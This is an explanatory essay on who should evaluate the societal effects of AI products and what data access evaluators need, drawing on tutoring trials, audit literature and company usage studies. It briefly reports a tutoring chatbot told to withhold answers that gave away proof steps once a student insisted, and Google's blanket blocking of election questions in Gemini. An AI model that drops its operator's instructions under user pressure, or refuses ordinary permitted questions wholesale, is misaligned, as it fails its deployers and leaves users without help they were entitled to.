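# Who should evaluate the societal effects of AI products, and what access evaluators need

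## The products, the effects and the possible evaluators

The societal effects of AI products are the changes that chatbots, companion apps, coding agents and similar software cause in the people who use them, people who never do, and institutions such as schools and labour markets. Evaluating those effects means measuring them and judging how much they matter. The companies that make and distribute the products hold most of the records of how people use them, but they also have a financial stake in what an evaluation finds. Universities, charities, journalists and government bodies usually have a smaller financial stake, but most of them start with no records.

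Schoolwork is a useful example because schools already test what pupils can do unaided and because students use AI so much. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research showing that college-age users send nearly half of all messages to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning. Suppose a company of a dozen people makes a homework-help chatbot for secondary-school pupils. A large AI laboratory trained the underlying model, and the company pays to use it through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one firm's software send text to another's and receive a reply. The company writes the standing instructions that make the model behave like a tutor, designs the screens, and sells subscriptions through an app store.

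The laboratory is the **model developer**, the organisation that trains the underlying model. The small company is the **application developer**, which turns the model into a product for a particular use and set of users. A **platform operator** hosts or distributes many applications. In the example, the app store is one and the laboratory is another, because its API serves many products besides the tutor. A **third-party evaluator** is a person or body outside the company whose product is being assessed, such as a university education department, a parents' charity, a newspaper or an exam regulator. A company that assesses its own product carries out a **first-party evaluation**. If the laboratory assessed the tutor, neither term would fit well, because the laboratory is a separate company but earns money on every message and would be partly testing its own model.

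*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) points out that one company often fills several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells ChatGPT to the public, and runs an API for other firms. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page also lists an education edition of ChatGPT. A pupil who does her homework with ChatGPT is using the model developer's own product, with no smaller company in between. Firms also develop products together. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a Google model in Eedi's maths platform, with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils with the AI's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Randomisation is an important strength of the trial,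 but the model developer and the application developer were testing their joint product.

### What each of them can see

Say a fourteen-year-old types in a quadratic equation one evening, gets a hint, and writes back that she just wants the answer.

The application developer can see nearly all of this. A leak in early 2026 showed how much such companies keep. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the makers of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had left their database open. A security researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files held each user's complete chat history with timestamps, the name they had given the chatbot, the settings, and the model they had picked.

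The small company has no data on the pupil's life outside its product. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, ran a tutor much like the one in the example, on OpenAI's API, in a university mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon. Their system logged timestamps, requests, sessions and messages, but they had to get grades from the course records and run a survey to measure students' confidence in their own ability. A company selling subscriptions to pupils all over the country has no access to course records, so it can count how often the pupil asked for the answer but can't tell whether she passed.

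The laboratory receives the text but may not keep it for long. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and some API features also store conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can have their content left out of the abuse logs under an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires developers to use this arrangement when they process the personal data of children under 13, or under the applicable age of digital consent. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a scrambled version of each user's name or email address to every request, so that OpenAI can distinguish users without knowing who they are. If the small company does not do this, the laboratory may be unable to tell which messages came from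 the same pupil.

The app store operator sees different data. Apple's *App Store & Privacy* notice lists account and payment details, an age band, purchases, downloads and searches in the store, along with aggregate counts of app launches and deletions from users who agree to share them. It does not list what people type inside other companies' apps, but Apple has some influence over where that text goes. In November 2025, Cult of Mac reported, Apple began requiring apps to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. Apple's reviewers have rejected at least one app on this ground, according to a refusal quoted in *My App Review Rejection*, a developer's post on Apple's developer site.

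Third parties can't see any of the conversation unless a company or the pupil shares it, but they can open an account and try the tutor themselves. Some also have data the companies want, such as the pupil's exam results, which her school holds.

**Usage data** means a company's records of how people use its product: conversations, account details, timing, feedback and feature settings. Access can range from reading a published total, to asking the company's staff to compute a statistic, to reading the conversations or changing a feature for a random half of users.

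### Effects on the pupil, on other people and on schooling

A **human-interaction effect** is a change in a user's beliefs, feelings, skills or behaviour that comes from using the product. For the pupil, the obvious one is whether she learns any algebra. Chen and colleagues randomly gave 75 of their 153 students early access to both an open-ended chatbot and an interface that commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Before the others got access, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which everyone sat without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly, though with so few students the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Later, when everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score 3.02 points lower. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison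 because students chose how much to use the chatbot, and less confident students used it more. Even with the researchers' adjustment for earlier scores and confidence, some of the gap may exist because students who needed more help used the chatbot more.

Contractor and Reyes found a more positive result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, and a week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

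An **externality** is an effect on people who are not party to the use of the product. If the pupil's teacher grades on a curve, her better homework pushes a classmate's mark down. The teacher may plan the next lesson around marks that no longer reflect what the class understands, or spend evenings trying to work out who wrote what. None of these people has opened the app, and they need not appear anywhere in its database. (Weidinger and colleagues use "externalities" more loosely, to include unintended effects on the user.)

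A **systemic impact** is an effect on institutions, markets or society as a whole that emerges from many uses combined. For example, homework might stop working as practice across a whole school system. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. The fall was 26.9% for college students and 9.0% for middle-school students, and ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. The divergence disappeared in supervised placement tests, which is hard to explain if students had simply become quicker at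 word problems.

The same researchers also checked what college students retained. On supervised test questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide uncertainty range of 2% to 44%. The researchers inferred AI use from this pattern and did not observe any students using a chatbot. The pattern is still informative, and neither OpenAI nor the maker of a homework app could have found it in its own logs. The data came from a company whose product the students were using while they apparently had a chatbot open elsewhere.

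Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months and slowly comes to depend on it, although each reply would pass a standard safety test. Suppose the same happens with the homework tutor. The pupil starts confiding in it and stops seeing her friends, and her parents lose sleep and pay for a therapist. Her dependence is a human-interaction effect. The burden on her parents is an externality, even if they pay for the subscription, because they don't use the tutor themselves. If so many families are affected that school counsellors have a waiting list, that is a systemic impact.

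So all three labels can apply to one chain of events, and an evaluator can assign them by asking who bears each effect. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction between "personal" and "external" impact. Separating the effects is useful because the evidence for them is in different places. The night-time sessions are in the company's logs, but somebody has to talk to the parents to learn how they were affected, so an evaluator with only the logs will count one affected person in a household of four.

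### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted evaluations by what the evaluator examines. At the *capability* layer, the evaluator tests the AI system and its technical parts, most often by prompting it and scoring the outputs. At the *human interaction* layer, the evaluator studies people using the system. At the *systemic impact* layer, the evaluator studies the larger structure around the system, such as an economy or a school system. In their example of misinformation, an evaluator can measure how often a model produces false statements, then whether people who read them come to believe them, and then whether trust in shared media falls.

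A capability test of the homework tutor might give it 500 algebra questions and mark the answers. The Carnegie Mellon trial belongs to the second layer and the ALEKS analysis to the third. Weidinger and colleagues also place research on how students use AI for assignments, and when that counts as cheating, in the third layer. They describe the boundaries as gradual, and evaluators can work at all three layers at once. Externalities can appear at more than one layer. For example, the classmate's lower mark could show up in a study of one classroom or in national grade statistics. The paper assigns the main responsibility for the first layer to model developers, for the second to application developers, and for the third to third parties.

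It also includes a count of every evaluation of generative AI's social and ethical risks that the researchers and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary by Weidinger and Isaac (2023), reports that 85.6% of these were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer. These shares describe 2023 and were rough even then, because the researchers did not assume that they had found everything, and they counted a set of test prompts as one evaluation, just like a long study with human participants. But the imbalance is too large for these limitations to explain, so less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the people checking generative AI for social harm were mostly checking its outputs.

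Outputs alone are not enough to establish what happens at the other two layers. The Carnegie Mellon chatbot and the ChatGPT accounts that Contractor and Reyes provided both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's benchmark score would be the same in both trials, yet one found no detectable gain on an exam and the other found a gain that lasted a week. The trials differed in subject, time span and instructions to the model, and a benchmark of the model doesn't account for these differences. How students used the tool seems to matter too. In the second trial, the gains lasted among students who had the AI explain things and faded among those who had it write for them, although the latter were only a handful of people, 9% of AI users, who had chosen to work that way.

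Testing the finished product comes closer to measuring its effects on people, but does not fully measure them. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, in which unrestricted GPT-4 raised students' scores during maths practice by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. A second version, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as drawing on teachers' input and giving hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. Anyone comparing the two versions' outputs would have noticed that one gave answers away, but the 17% figure came from an exam the students took.

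A tester who sends only single prompts may not even notice that a chatbot gives away answers. Chen and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to withhold final answers and complete proof steps, and it began by asking proper guiding questions. But when one student replied "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", it gave away the steps one by one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that tests of isolated replies overlook effects that build up over a conversation, treat all users as the same, and measure what a system can do rather than how it affects people. They think output tests can earn more trust if experiments with people first link a pattern in the outputs to a harm. Evaluators can then screen for that pattern with little effort. Trials with individual users also have limits. A trial in one mathematics course can show that a student relies too much on a chatbot, but it cannot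 show whether universities have stopped trusting homework marks.

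## The arguments for developers, platform operators and outsiders

When Weidinger and colleagues divided up the three layers, they wrote that application developers are "best placed" to evaluate human-interaction effects and possible externalities. They added that a developer's own usage data puts it in a "key position" to study systemic impacts too. Third parties, to whom they assign the systemic layer, may also do well at the human-interaction layer in particular fields, especially where the stakes are high. The whole allocation takes up a few paragraphs and leaves much of the reasoning unstated. Filled in, the argument for the application developer runs roughly like this:

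1. The application developer knows the product and its users.
2. It holds the data on how people use the product.
3. It can change the product.
4. Whoever has these advantages will evaluate the product's effects best.

The claims about knowledge, data and control are largely true when the effects fall on users, but the conclusion that whoever has these advantages will evaluate best is much less well supported.

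### Knowledge, data and control

The makers of the homework tutor know things that the laboratory doesn't, such as which syllabus the pupils follow and which instruction they added last month to stop the tutor giving away answers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues more generally that companies that train models are unlikely to have the capacity or the sector knowledge to adapt them to many different uses. But those who adapt models range from individuals to large corporations, so their knowledge will vary widely.

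A developer can also know who its intended users are without knowing what they will do. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on other people's models and surveyed another 86. They then compared the answers with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms linked to news coverage. Survey respondents scored the importance of preventing several kinds of failure from 1 to 5. Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes users relying too heavily on the output, came last at 4.21, yet it featured in 30.9% of the incidents. A pupil who gets the tutor to do her homework would fall into this category.

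This is suggestive at best. A score of 4.21 does not show indifference, and harmful or biased output scored only 4.24. The incidents were also not failures of the respondents' own products, and many involved image recognition, which few of them worked on. The interviews are stronger evidence. Thirteen of the 16 developers raised harmful or biased output as a concern, and six raised irresponsible use. Fourteen described testing for failures, but only three described working out who the software's users were and what might be sensitive for them.

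*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap among people who publish models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Of 461,181 model cards (the documents that describe each model), 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substance, mostly because the publisher had left the template blank. Where publishers did name risks, overreliance and loss of human agency made up 0.6% of the mentions, compared with 7% in a repository of risks drawn from research and industry frameworks and 2% of recorded incidents. Many of these model developers may never meet a user, so a company that answers support emails from parents could well do better. But the risks that publishers named were often ones a programmer can check without involving users, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

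The developer does control the data, but the data mostly describe how people use the product, and someone still has to infer the effects of that use. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Nicholas (2024) describes a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The user could be running a phishing scam or trying to recover money from an acquaintance without an argument, and the chat log would look the same. Similarly, a request to solve an equation in the homework tutor's logs could come from a pupil copying the answer or from one checking their own solution.

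The claim that usage data equips developers to study systemic impact is stronger for OpenAI than for a tutoring company of a dozen people, whose records cover one product. If a pupil gets tired of hints and opens ChatGPT instead, the tutoring company can't tell her from a pupil who has finished for the night. OpenAI would see that conversation, but it has no record of how pupils did their homework before ChatGPT existed, and the ALEKS analysis depended on years of such records.

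The strongest argument for developers is that they control the product. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, argue for audits by a company's own staff. They point out that an external auditor can usually examine only a system's outputs, and tends to arrive after launch, when the system has already affected people. Employees have access to training data, earlier versions, design documents and the people who made the decisions, and they can persuade the company to abandon a product before anyone uses it.

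The paper proposes an audit with five stages. The auditors first establish what the product is for and whom it might affect, then map who is building it and how it could fail. They collect the documentation, test the system, and finally weigh the results and agree a plan with the engineers. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary consultancy that has two commissions. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors realise that it will work badly for some autistic people and for people whose cultures treat smiling in photographs differently, and the engineers can use more varied training data or make the feature optional. The other is a tool to screen for child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. In that case, the company might delay or cancel the project. Outsiders could not do any of this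 before launch unless the company invited them.

The tutoring company could likewise give a random half of its pupils a hints-only version for a term, then give both halves the same problems to solve without help, and keep the version whose pupils did better. A university can build its own tutor and test it, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, but it can't alter the one that pupils are paying for. Because the company controls the product, it can also stop the trial in week three if the early results look bad.

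### Being able, being obliged and being believed

None of this guarantees that anyone at the company will ask an awkward question or publish the answer, or that readers will believe it.

In Gao and colleagues' survey, developers rated the lack of staff at 4.26 out of 5 as an obstacle to dealing with AI failures, and the lack of time and money at 4.00. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that internal audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce legal risk, and can drift towards whatever is easiest to measure. They cite critics who said that Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, a seller of software for assessing job candidates, had promoted work on fairness while diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether their products were valid. Those cases predate ChatGPT, but a tutoring company could face a similar temptation. It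 could count the replies that contain a final answer in an afternoon, but it would need a year to find out whether pupils can do algebra next June, and the result might hurt sales.

A company that does study its product's effects may keep the findings to itself. HireVue commissioned an outside audit, controlled its scope, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also cite reports that Google and Facebook blocked or suppressed critical work by their own researchers.

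Credibility is a problem even for a company that behaves well. Suppose the tutoring company runs a careful trial, finds that pupils' unaided scores rose, and publishes the result. Readers cannot tell whether it would have published a fall, since a company that hides bad results would also publish a good one. Sensible readers therefore discount good results from both. This hurts the honest company, so it has a reason to commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds, or to let someone else check the work.

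Advocates of internal audits concede much of this. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues wrote in the 2020 paper that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and warned that audits could turn into reputation management. They described internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks. Raji, a lead author of that paper, was also the first author of *Outsider Oversight*, which accepts that internal audits are valuable but objects to relying on them alone. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the later one mainly argues against laws that ask companies for internal audits and nothing more.

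Weidinger and colleagues write that "primary responsibility" depends on who is best placed to evaluate. This also blurs the distinction between ability and obligation, which often fall to different parties. A chemical works that discharges into a river should pay for tests of the water even if a university has better instruments, because the works caused the discharge and profits from it. An exam board might easily be able to compare the grades of pupils who use the tutor with those of pupils who don't, but that doesn't oblige it to do the study. A company can also meet an obligation by paying for someone else's study or by opening its records to them, so a developer can be responsible for an evaluation without doing the research itself.

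Tying responsibility to ability can also excuse other companies. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to test applications built on language models, warns that such testing may shift the burden away from the developers of the most advanced models. If the tutor flatters pupils because of how the laboratory trained the model, it would be odd to make a firm of twelve people responsible for the whole investigation. Weidinger and colleagues partly guard against this by saying that all parties have some responsibility at every layer.

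They also want a "meaningful separation" between the people who develop a system and the people whose evaluations assure others that it is safe. Their reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If engineers tune the tutor every week against the same test of over-helpfulness, a good score eventually becomes weak evidence that the tutor isn't over-helpful. So the "best placed" claim makes most sense for evaluations that help a company improve its own product. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs an evaluation from someone who didn't build it.

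### Effects on people who never use the product

The developer's case is weakest on externalities. Part of the difficulty is that Weidinger and colleagues use the word in a looser sense. It is reasonable to ask the tutor's maker to look into whether the pupil comes to trust the tutor too much. But most of the argument no longer applies if the effect is that her classmate's grade falls, because the company doesn't know the classmate, has no data on him, and has no customer relationship through which he could complain. It can still change the product, but it would first have to find out that something was wrong.

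The company also has little reason to find out. If the tutor adds two hours to a teacher's marking each week, the extra work falls on the teacher or the school. The company would be paying for a study that could mainly lead to demands that it spend more money. Raji and colleagues describe the same pattern in predictive and other algorithmic policing software, where the vendor attends to the police officers who use the product, while residents of the policed neighbourhoods may have quite different expectations of it. In the model cards that Rao and colleagues examined, inequality, worse jobs, the devaluing of human work and environmental damage each accounted for between 0.1% and 0.3% of the risks that developers named. Socioeconomic and environmental harms together made up 18% of the risks in the research repository. They made up only 4% of recorded incidents, but that figure is probably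 too low, because slow and diffuse harms are hard to trace and seldom make the news.

The strength of the incentive problem depends on who buys the tutor. If schools buy it, teachers are close to being customers and the company will hear about the marking, but the company may not hear about it if parents are the buyers. In either case, an outside study of classmates or teachers would benefit from the company's help, because its records show which pupils used the tutor and how much.

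### The view from the platform

A platform operator can compare products, which no single application developer can do from its own records. If forty tutoring apps run on one laboratory's API, the laboratory could in principle check whether the apps that give answers away keep their pupils longer. If the same fault appeared in thirty of them, the laboratory would have good reason to suspect the model rather than the instructions each company wrote. Weidinger and colleagues do not give platform operators a separate layer, but the operators' ability to compare products is a reason to consider them separately.

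Platforms can give outsiders data on many models at once. OpenRouter, which offers access to hundreds of models through a single API, lists the public apps that use each model most in a given week and how much text they process, measured in tokens. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) combined these lists to work out which apps use which models, and reported 17.4 billion tokens for Chub AI and 13.4 billion for OpenRouter's own chatroom. Similarly, Rao and colleagues could compare hundreds of thousands of model cards because one site hosts them all and lets outsiders download them.

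A token count measures how much text passed through an app, but not how that text affected the reader. Some apps also refuse to let OpenRouter display their usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, does not cover enterprise use or models that people run on their own machines. It infers users' locations from billing details, so a tutoring company's pupils could be recorded at its office address even if they live hundreds of miles away.

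Contracts further restrict what developers can study. In its services agreement with business customers, OpenAI agrees to use their content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Those purposes would cover a search for predatory messages to children, but a study of whether pupils learn less algebra would be hard to justify under them, although OpenAI could ask the tutoring company to agree to one. If the tutor runs as an app inside ChatGPT, different rules apply. Under the *Plugin terms*, OpenAI's agreement with the user governs what OpenAI does with the app's responses in a conversation, which may include developing and improving its services. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have almost no access to the tutor or fairly open access, depending on whether it runs inside ChatGPT.

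Looser contracts would raise privacy concerns. Nicholas notes that hosting services could in theory monitor how people use AI, but that these concerns grow as surveillance moves deeper into the technical infrastructure. For example, a pupil who chooses an AI tutor may not know which laboratory supplies its model.

The operator has commercial interests as well. An API provider that charges by the token earns more when pupils talk to a tutor all evening, so a finding that the most talkative tutors teach the least would reflect badly on some of its best customers. If the provider also sells its own chatbot to students, as OpenAI does, it would be ranking its competitors when it ranked tutoring apps. It might be tempted to go easy on the apps as customers or to be harsh on them as competitors, and a reader would have trouble telling which had happened.

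### Outsiders and governments

Weidinger and colleagues favour third parties for evaluating systemic impact because they can have specialist knowledge of a field such as health or finance, access to public data, and time. A university education department, for example, has no AI tutor to sell and knows how to write a fair test for pupils to take without one. It can give that test to users of five rival tutors, which none of the five companies could easily arrange, and test the same pupils again three years later.

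Outsiders have a strong record of evaluating earlier kinds of algorithm. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists, regulators, campaigners and law firms with uncovering bias in software for hiring, tenant screening, criminal justice and public health. Companies suspended or redesigned some products as a result, and some claimants won in court. Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept its word. Repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. These examples are all successes, and they leave out the investigations that people gave up because they couldn't get the data.

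That happens because outsiders usually work on the company's terms. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Invited auditors can have trouble too. HireVue's auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of its candidate assessments and never independently evaluated the company's data or models. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to organic food, and all of them gave auditors some way to get otherwise confidential information.

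Without usage data, outsiders can find a fault in an AI product and still be unable to judge the remedy. Nicholas describes how the AI Democracy Project, a research group, found in 2024 that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, including incorrect polling places. Shortly afterwards, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections in any country. This may have spared many people bad information, or cut off a source they were using to inform themselves. Outsiders could not tell which, because they did not know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections or what they asked.

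Outsiders also have blind spots. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, accounted for over 22% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified but 17% of the risks in the research repository. Misinformation accounted for 13% of the incidents and 6% of the risks. Raji and colleagues warn that academics may favour questions that are new to their discipline over those that matter most to the people affected, so they want journalists, law firms and public-interest groups to have access as well. Funding is also uneven. Nicholas called researchers who study the misuse of AI relatively well funded by philanthropy, but that funding would do little for a parents' charity that wanted to follow 500 pupils for three years.

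Working outside the company does not make an evaluator independent. Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself when the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and decides what the auditor may see, and little happens afterwards. An academic who needs the same company's permission to get next year's data has a milder form of this problem.

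Governments can escape some of these limits. They are responsible for long-term public safety, they can pass laws that compel companies to hand over records, and in many countries they already hold the exam results. But a ministry that has bought the tutor for every school has reason to hope it works, and many agencies lack the staff for evaluations. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission because the agency could not otherwise do the work. Raji and colleagues also criticise the Food and Drug Administration for largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks, based on limited historical data, when it assesses AI medical devices.

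Their other example of government failure is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly tests face-recognition software. Companies gave NIST access that most outsiders lack, letting it run their models through a special API without handing the models over. Yet for years NIST did not measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Then Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial face-analysis systems had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. When NIST finally measured such differences, it found that some people of Asian and African American descent were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

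## What companies learn from their own usage data

The argument for letting companies evaluate their own products depends heavily on the data they hold. Since late 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have published studies of this data, several covering more than a million conversations. The data has proved very useful for counting what people ask chatbots to do and for finding rare signs of distress, but much less useful for working out what happens to people as a result.

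### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so companies have good reason not to let their researchers browse the records. Researchers also couldn't read a million conversations. Companies address both problems with **privacy-preserving analysis**, in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only totals or summaries.

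Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one such system, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Suppose someone spends six messages getting help with a quadratic equation from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The system handles the conversation in four steps:

1. Claude answers set questions about the conversation, such as its topic, its language and the number of turns. The topic might come out as "help with algebra homework". Claude has instructions to leave out private details, such as the name of a school.
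2. Software groups conversations whose descriptions have similar meanings, so this one joins many others about school maths.
3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where "algebra homework" might come under "maths" and then "education".

The system drops any group with too few users or conversations, because a very unusual topic could identify someone. Claude then checks the remaining summaries for identifying details before an analyst sees them. The analyst learns roughly how many conversations were about algebra homework but never sees any user's equations. Anthropic staff were the only analysts until a 2026 pilot, in which three outside research groups designed studies for the system.

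OpenAI's researchers started from fixed lists of categories instead. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one message from each. A program removed personal details from the message, and a language model then assigned it to a category on each of several lists, such as work or non-work, or one of 24 topics. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" means nothing on its own. The researchers saw only the categories.

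A fixed list of categories makes it easy to track usage from month to month, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. Anthropic instead derives its groups from the conversations themselves. This let it find uses it wasn't looking for, such as dream interpretation and crossword hints, as well as a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. No single conversation in that network had broken Anthropic's rules, so checking conversations one at a time would not have flagged any of them.

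The results of either method depend on how well the model sorts conversations. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues compared their model's choices with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another chatbot that people had agreed to share. They could not have run the same check on private ChatGPT messages without reading them, so the test assumes that the model makes similar mistakes on both. To check an early study of work tasks, Anthropic's researchers reviewed real conversations by hand, 100 that the system had flagged and 100 chosen at random. Anthropic also lets the team that enforces its usage rules trace a suspicious group of conversations to the individual accounts behind it, under strict access controls.

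Linking conversations to facts about the users needs more protection. To find out how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, the OpenAI team used a data clean room, a computing environment in which two parties can run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor supplied job and education details from public sources for about 130,000 users. Six of the paper's authors and then the vendor had to approve each calculation, and no result could describe fewer than 100 people. If the sample contained only 99 anaesthetists, for example, they might be grouped with other medical professionals.

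Minimums like this one protect users, but they also hide problems that involve few people. If forty pupils at one school used a chatbot to torment a classmate, a 100-person minimum would remove their conversations from the results.

### Counting what people ask for

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, searches for information and help with writing made up about 77% of conversations. Work accounted for 27% of messages in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier, mostly because existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages.

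Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. An earlier ranking, compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. People who post about a chatbot online are unlikely to be typical users, and a random sample of messages avoids that problem. But a small share of messages can still involve many people. At the volume of June 2025, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

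Other companies' figures differ, partly because they have different users. Anthropic found that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of its first million conversations, and teaching and learning more than 7%. The OpenAI team found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an Anthropic study. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI's figure covers all messages and Anthropic's covers only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

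Microsoft has studied two versions of its Copilot assistant. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 conversations from the first nine months of 2024. A model classified the work activities in each conversation and rated whether Copilot had completed the task. Across types of activity, these completion ratings correlated with how often users clicked a thumbs-up button. Writing scored well on both measures, while visual design and data analysis scored poorly.

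*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its sample includes about 5.5 million sessions, but nearly all of them date from the summer of 2025 and were used to track changes over time. The main results come from February 2026 and are based on 175,274 prompts and a separate sample of 105,000 conversations. Looking for information and refining text accounted for almost 60% of prompts. At least 82% of use was for work, a much larger share than on ChatGPT's consumer plans.

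OpenAI has also studied its business customers. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked job titles to 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, again without reading the messages. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, ChatGPT's text output grew nearly fourfold by March 2026, so growth did not come only from new customers. A survey that asked firms only whether they use AI would have missed this increase.

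School pupils are missing from much of this work, even though tutoring is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT. The 2025 ChatGPT study excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, and Counts and colleagues excluded educational institutions. The ChatGPT study also left out deleted conversations. If people are more likely to delete conversations that embarrass them, the true share of personal topics is higher than 1.9%.

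### Finding rare signs of harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15%, including some of the same users, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that 0.07% comes to 560,000 people and 0.15% to 1.2 million.

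The companies' scale helps most in studying rare problems. Suppose a university team recruits 5,000 ChatGPT users. If 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the team should expect to find seven or eight, but could easily find three or thirteen by chance. That is too few to tell whether the signs are more common among young users or whether a new model has changed how often they appear. OpenAI could examine 1% of its users and still expect about 12,000 cases.

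Checking more users doesn't reduce the rate of classification errors, however. Suppose a model checks a million users, of whom 1,500 show the sign. It catches 90% of them, or 1,350 people, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 1,000. The company would then report a rate of roughly 0.24% when the true rate was 0.15%, and more than four in ten flagged users would be false alarms. Running the same model on 800 million users would give the same wrong rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The post doesn't give error rates for these estimates, so readers can't correct the estimates themselves.

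Anthropic has looked for harms that are harder to define. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest on each of the three risks, from none to severe.

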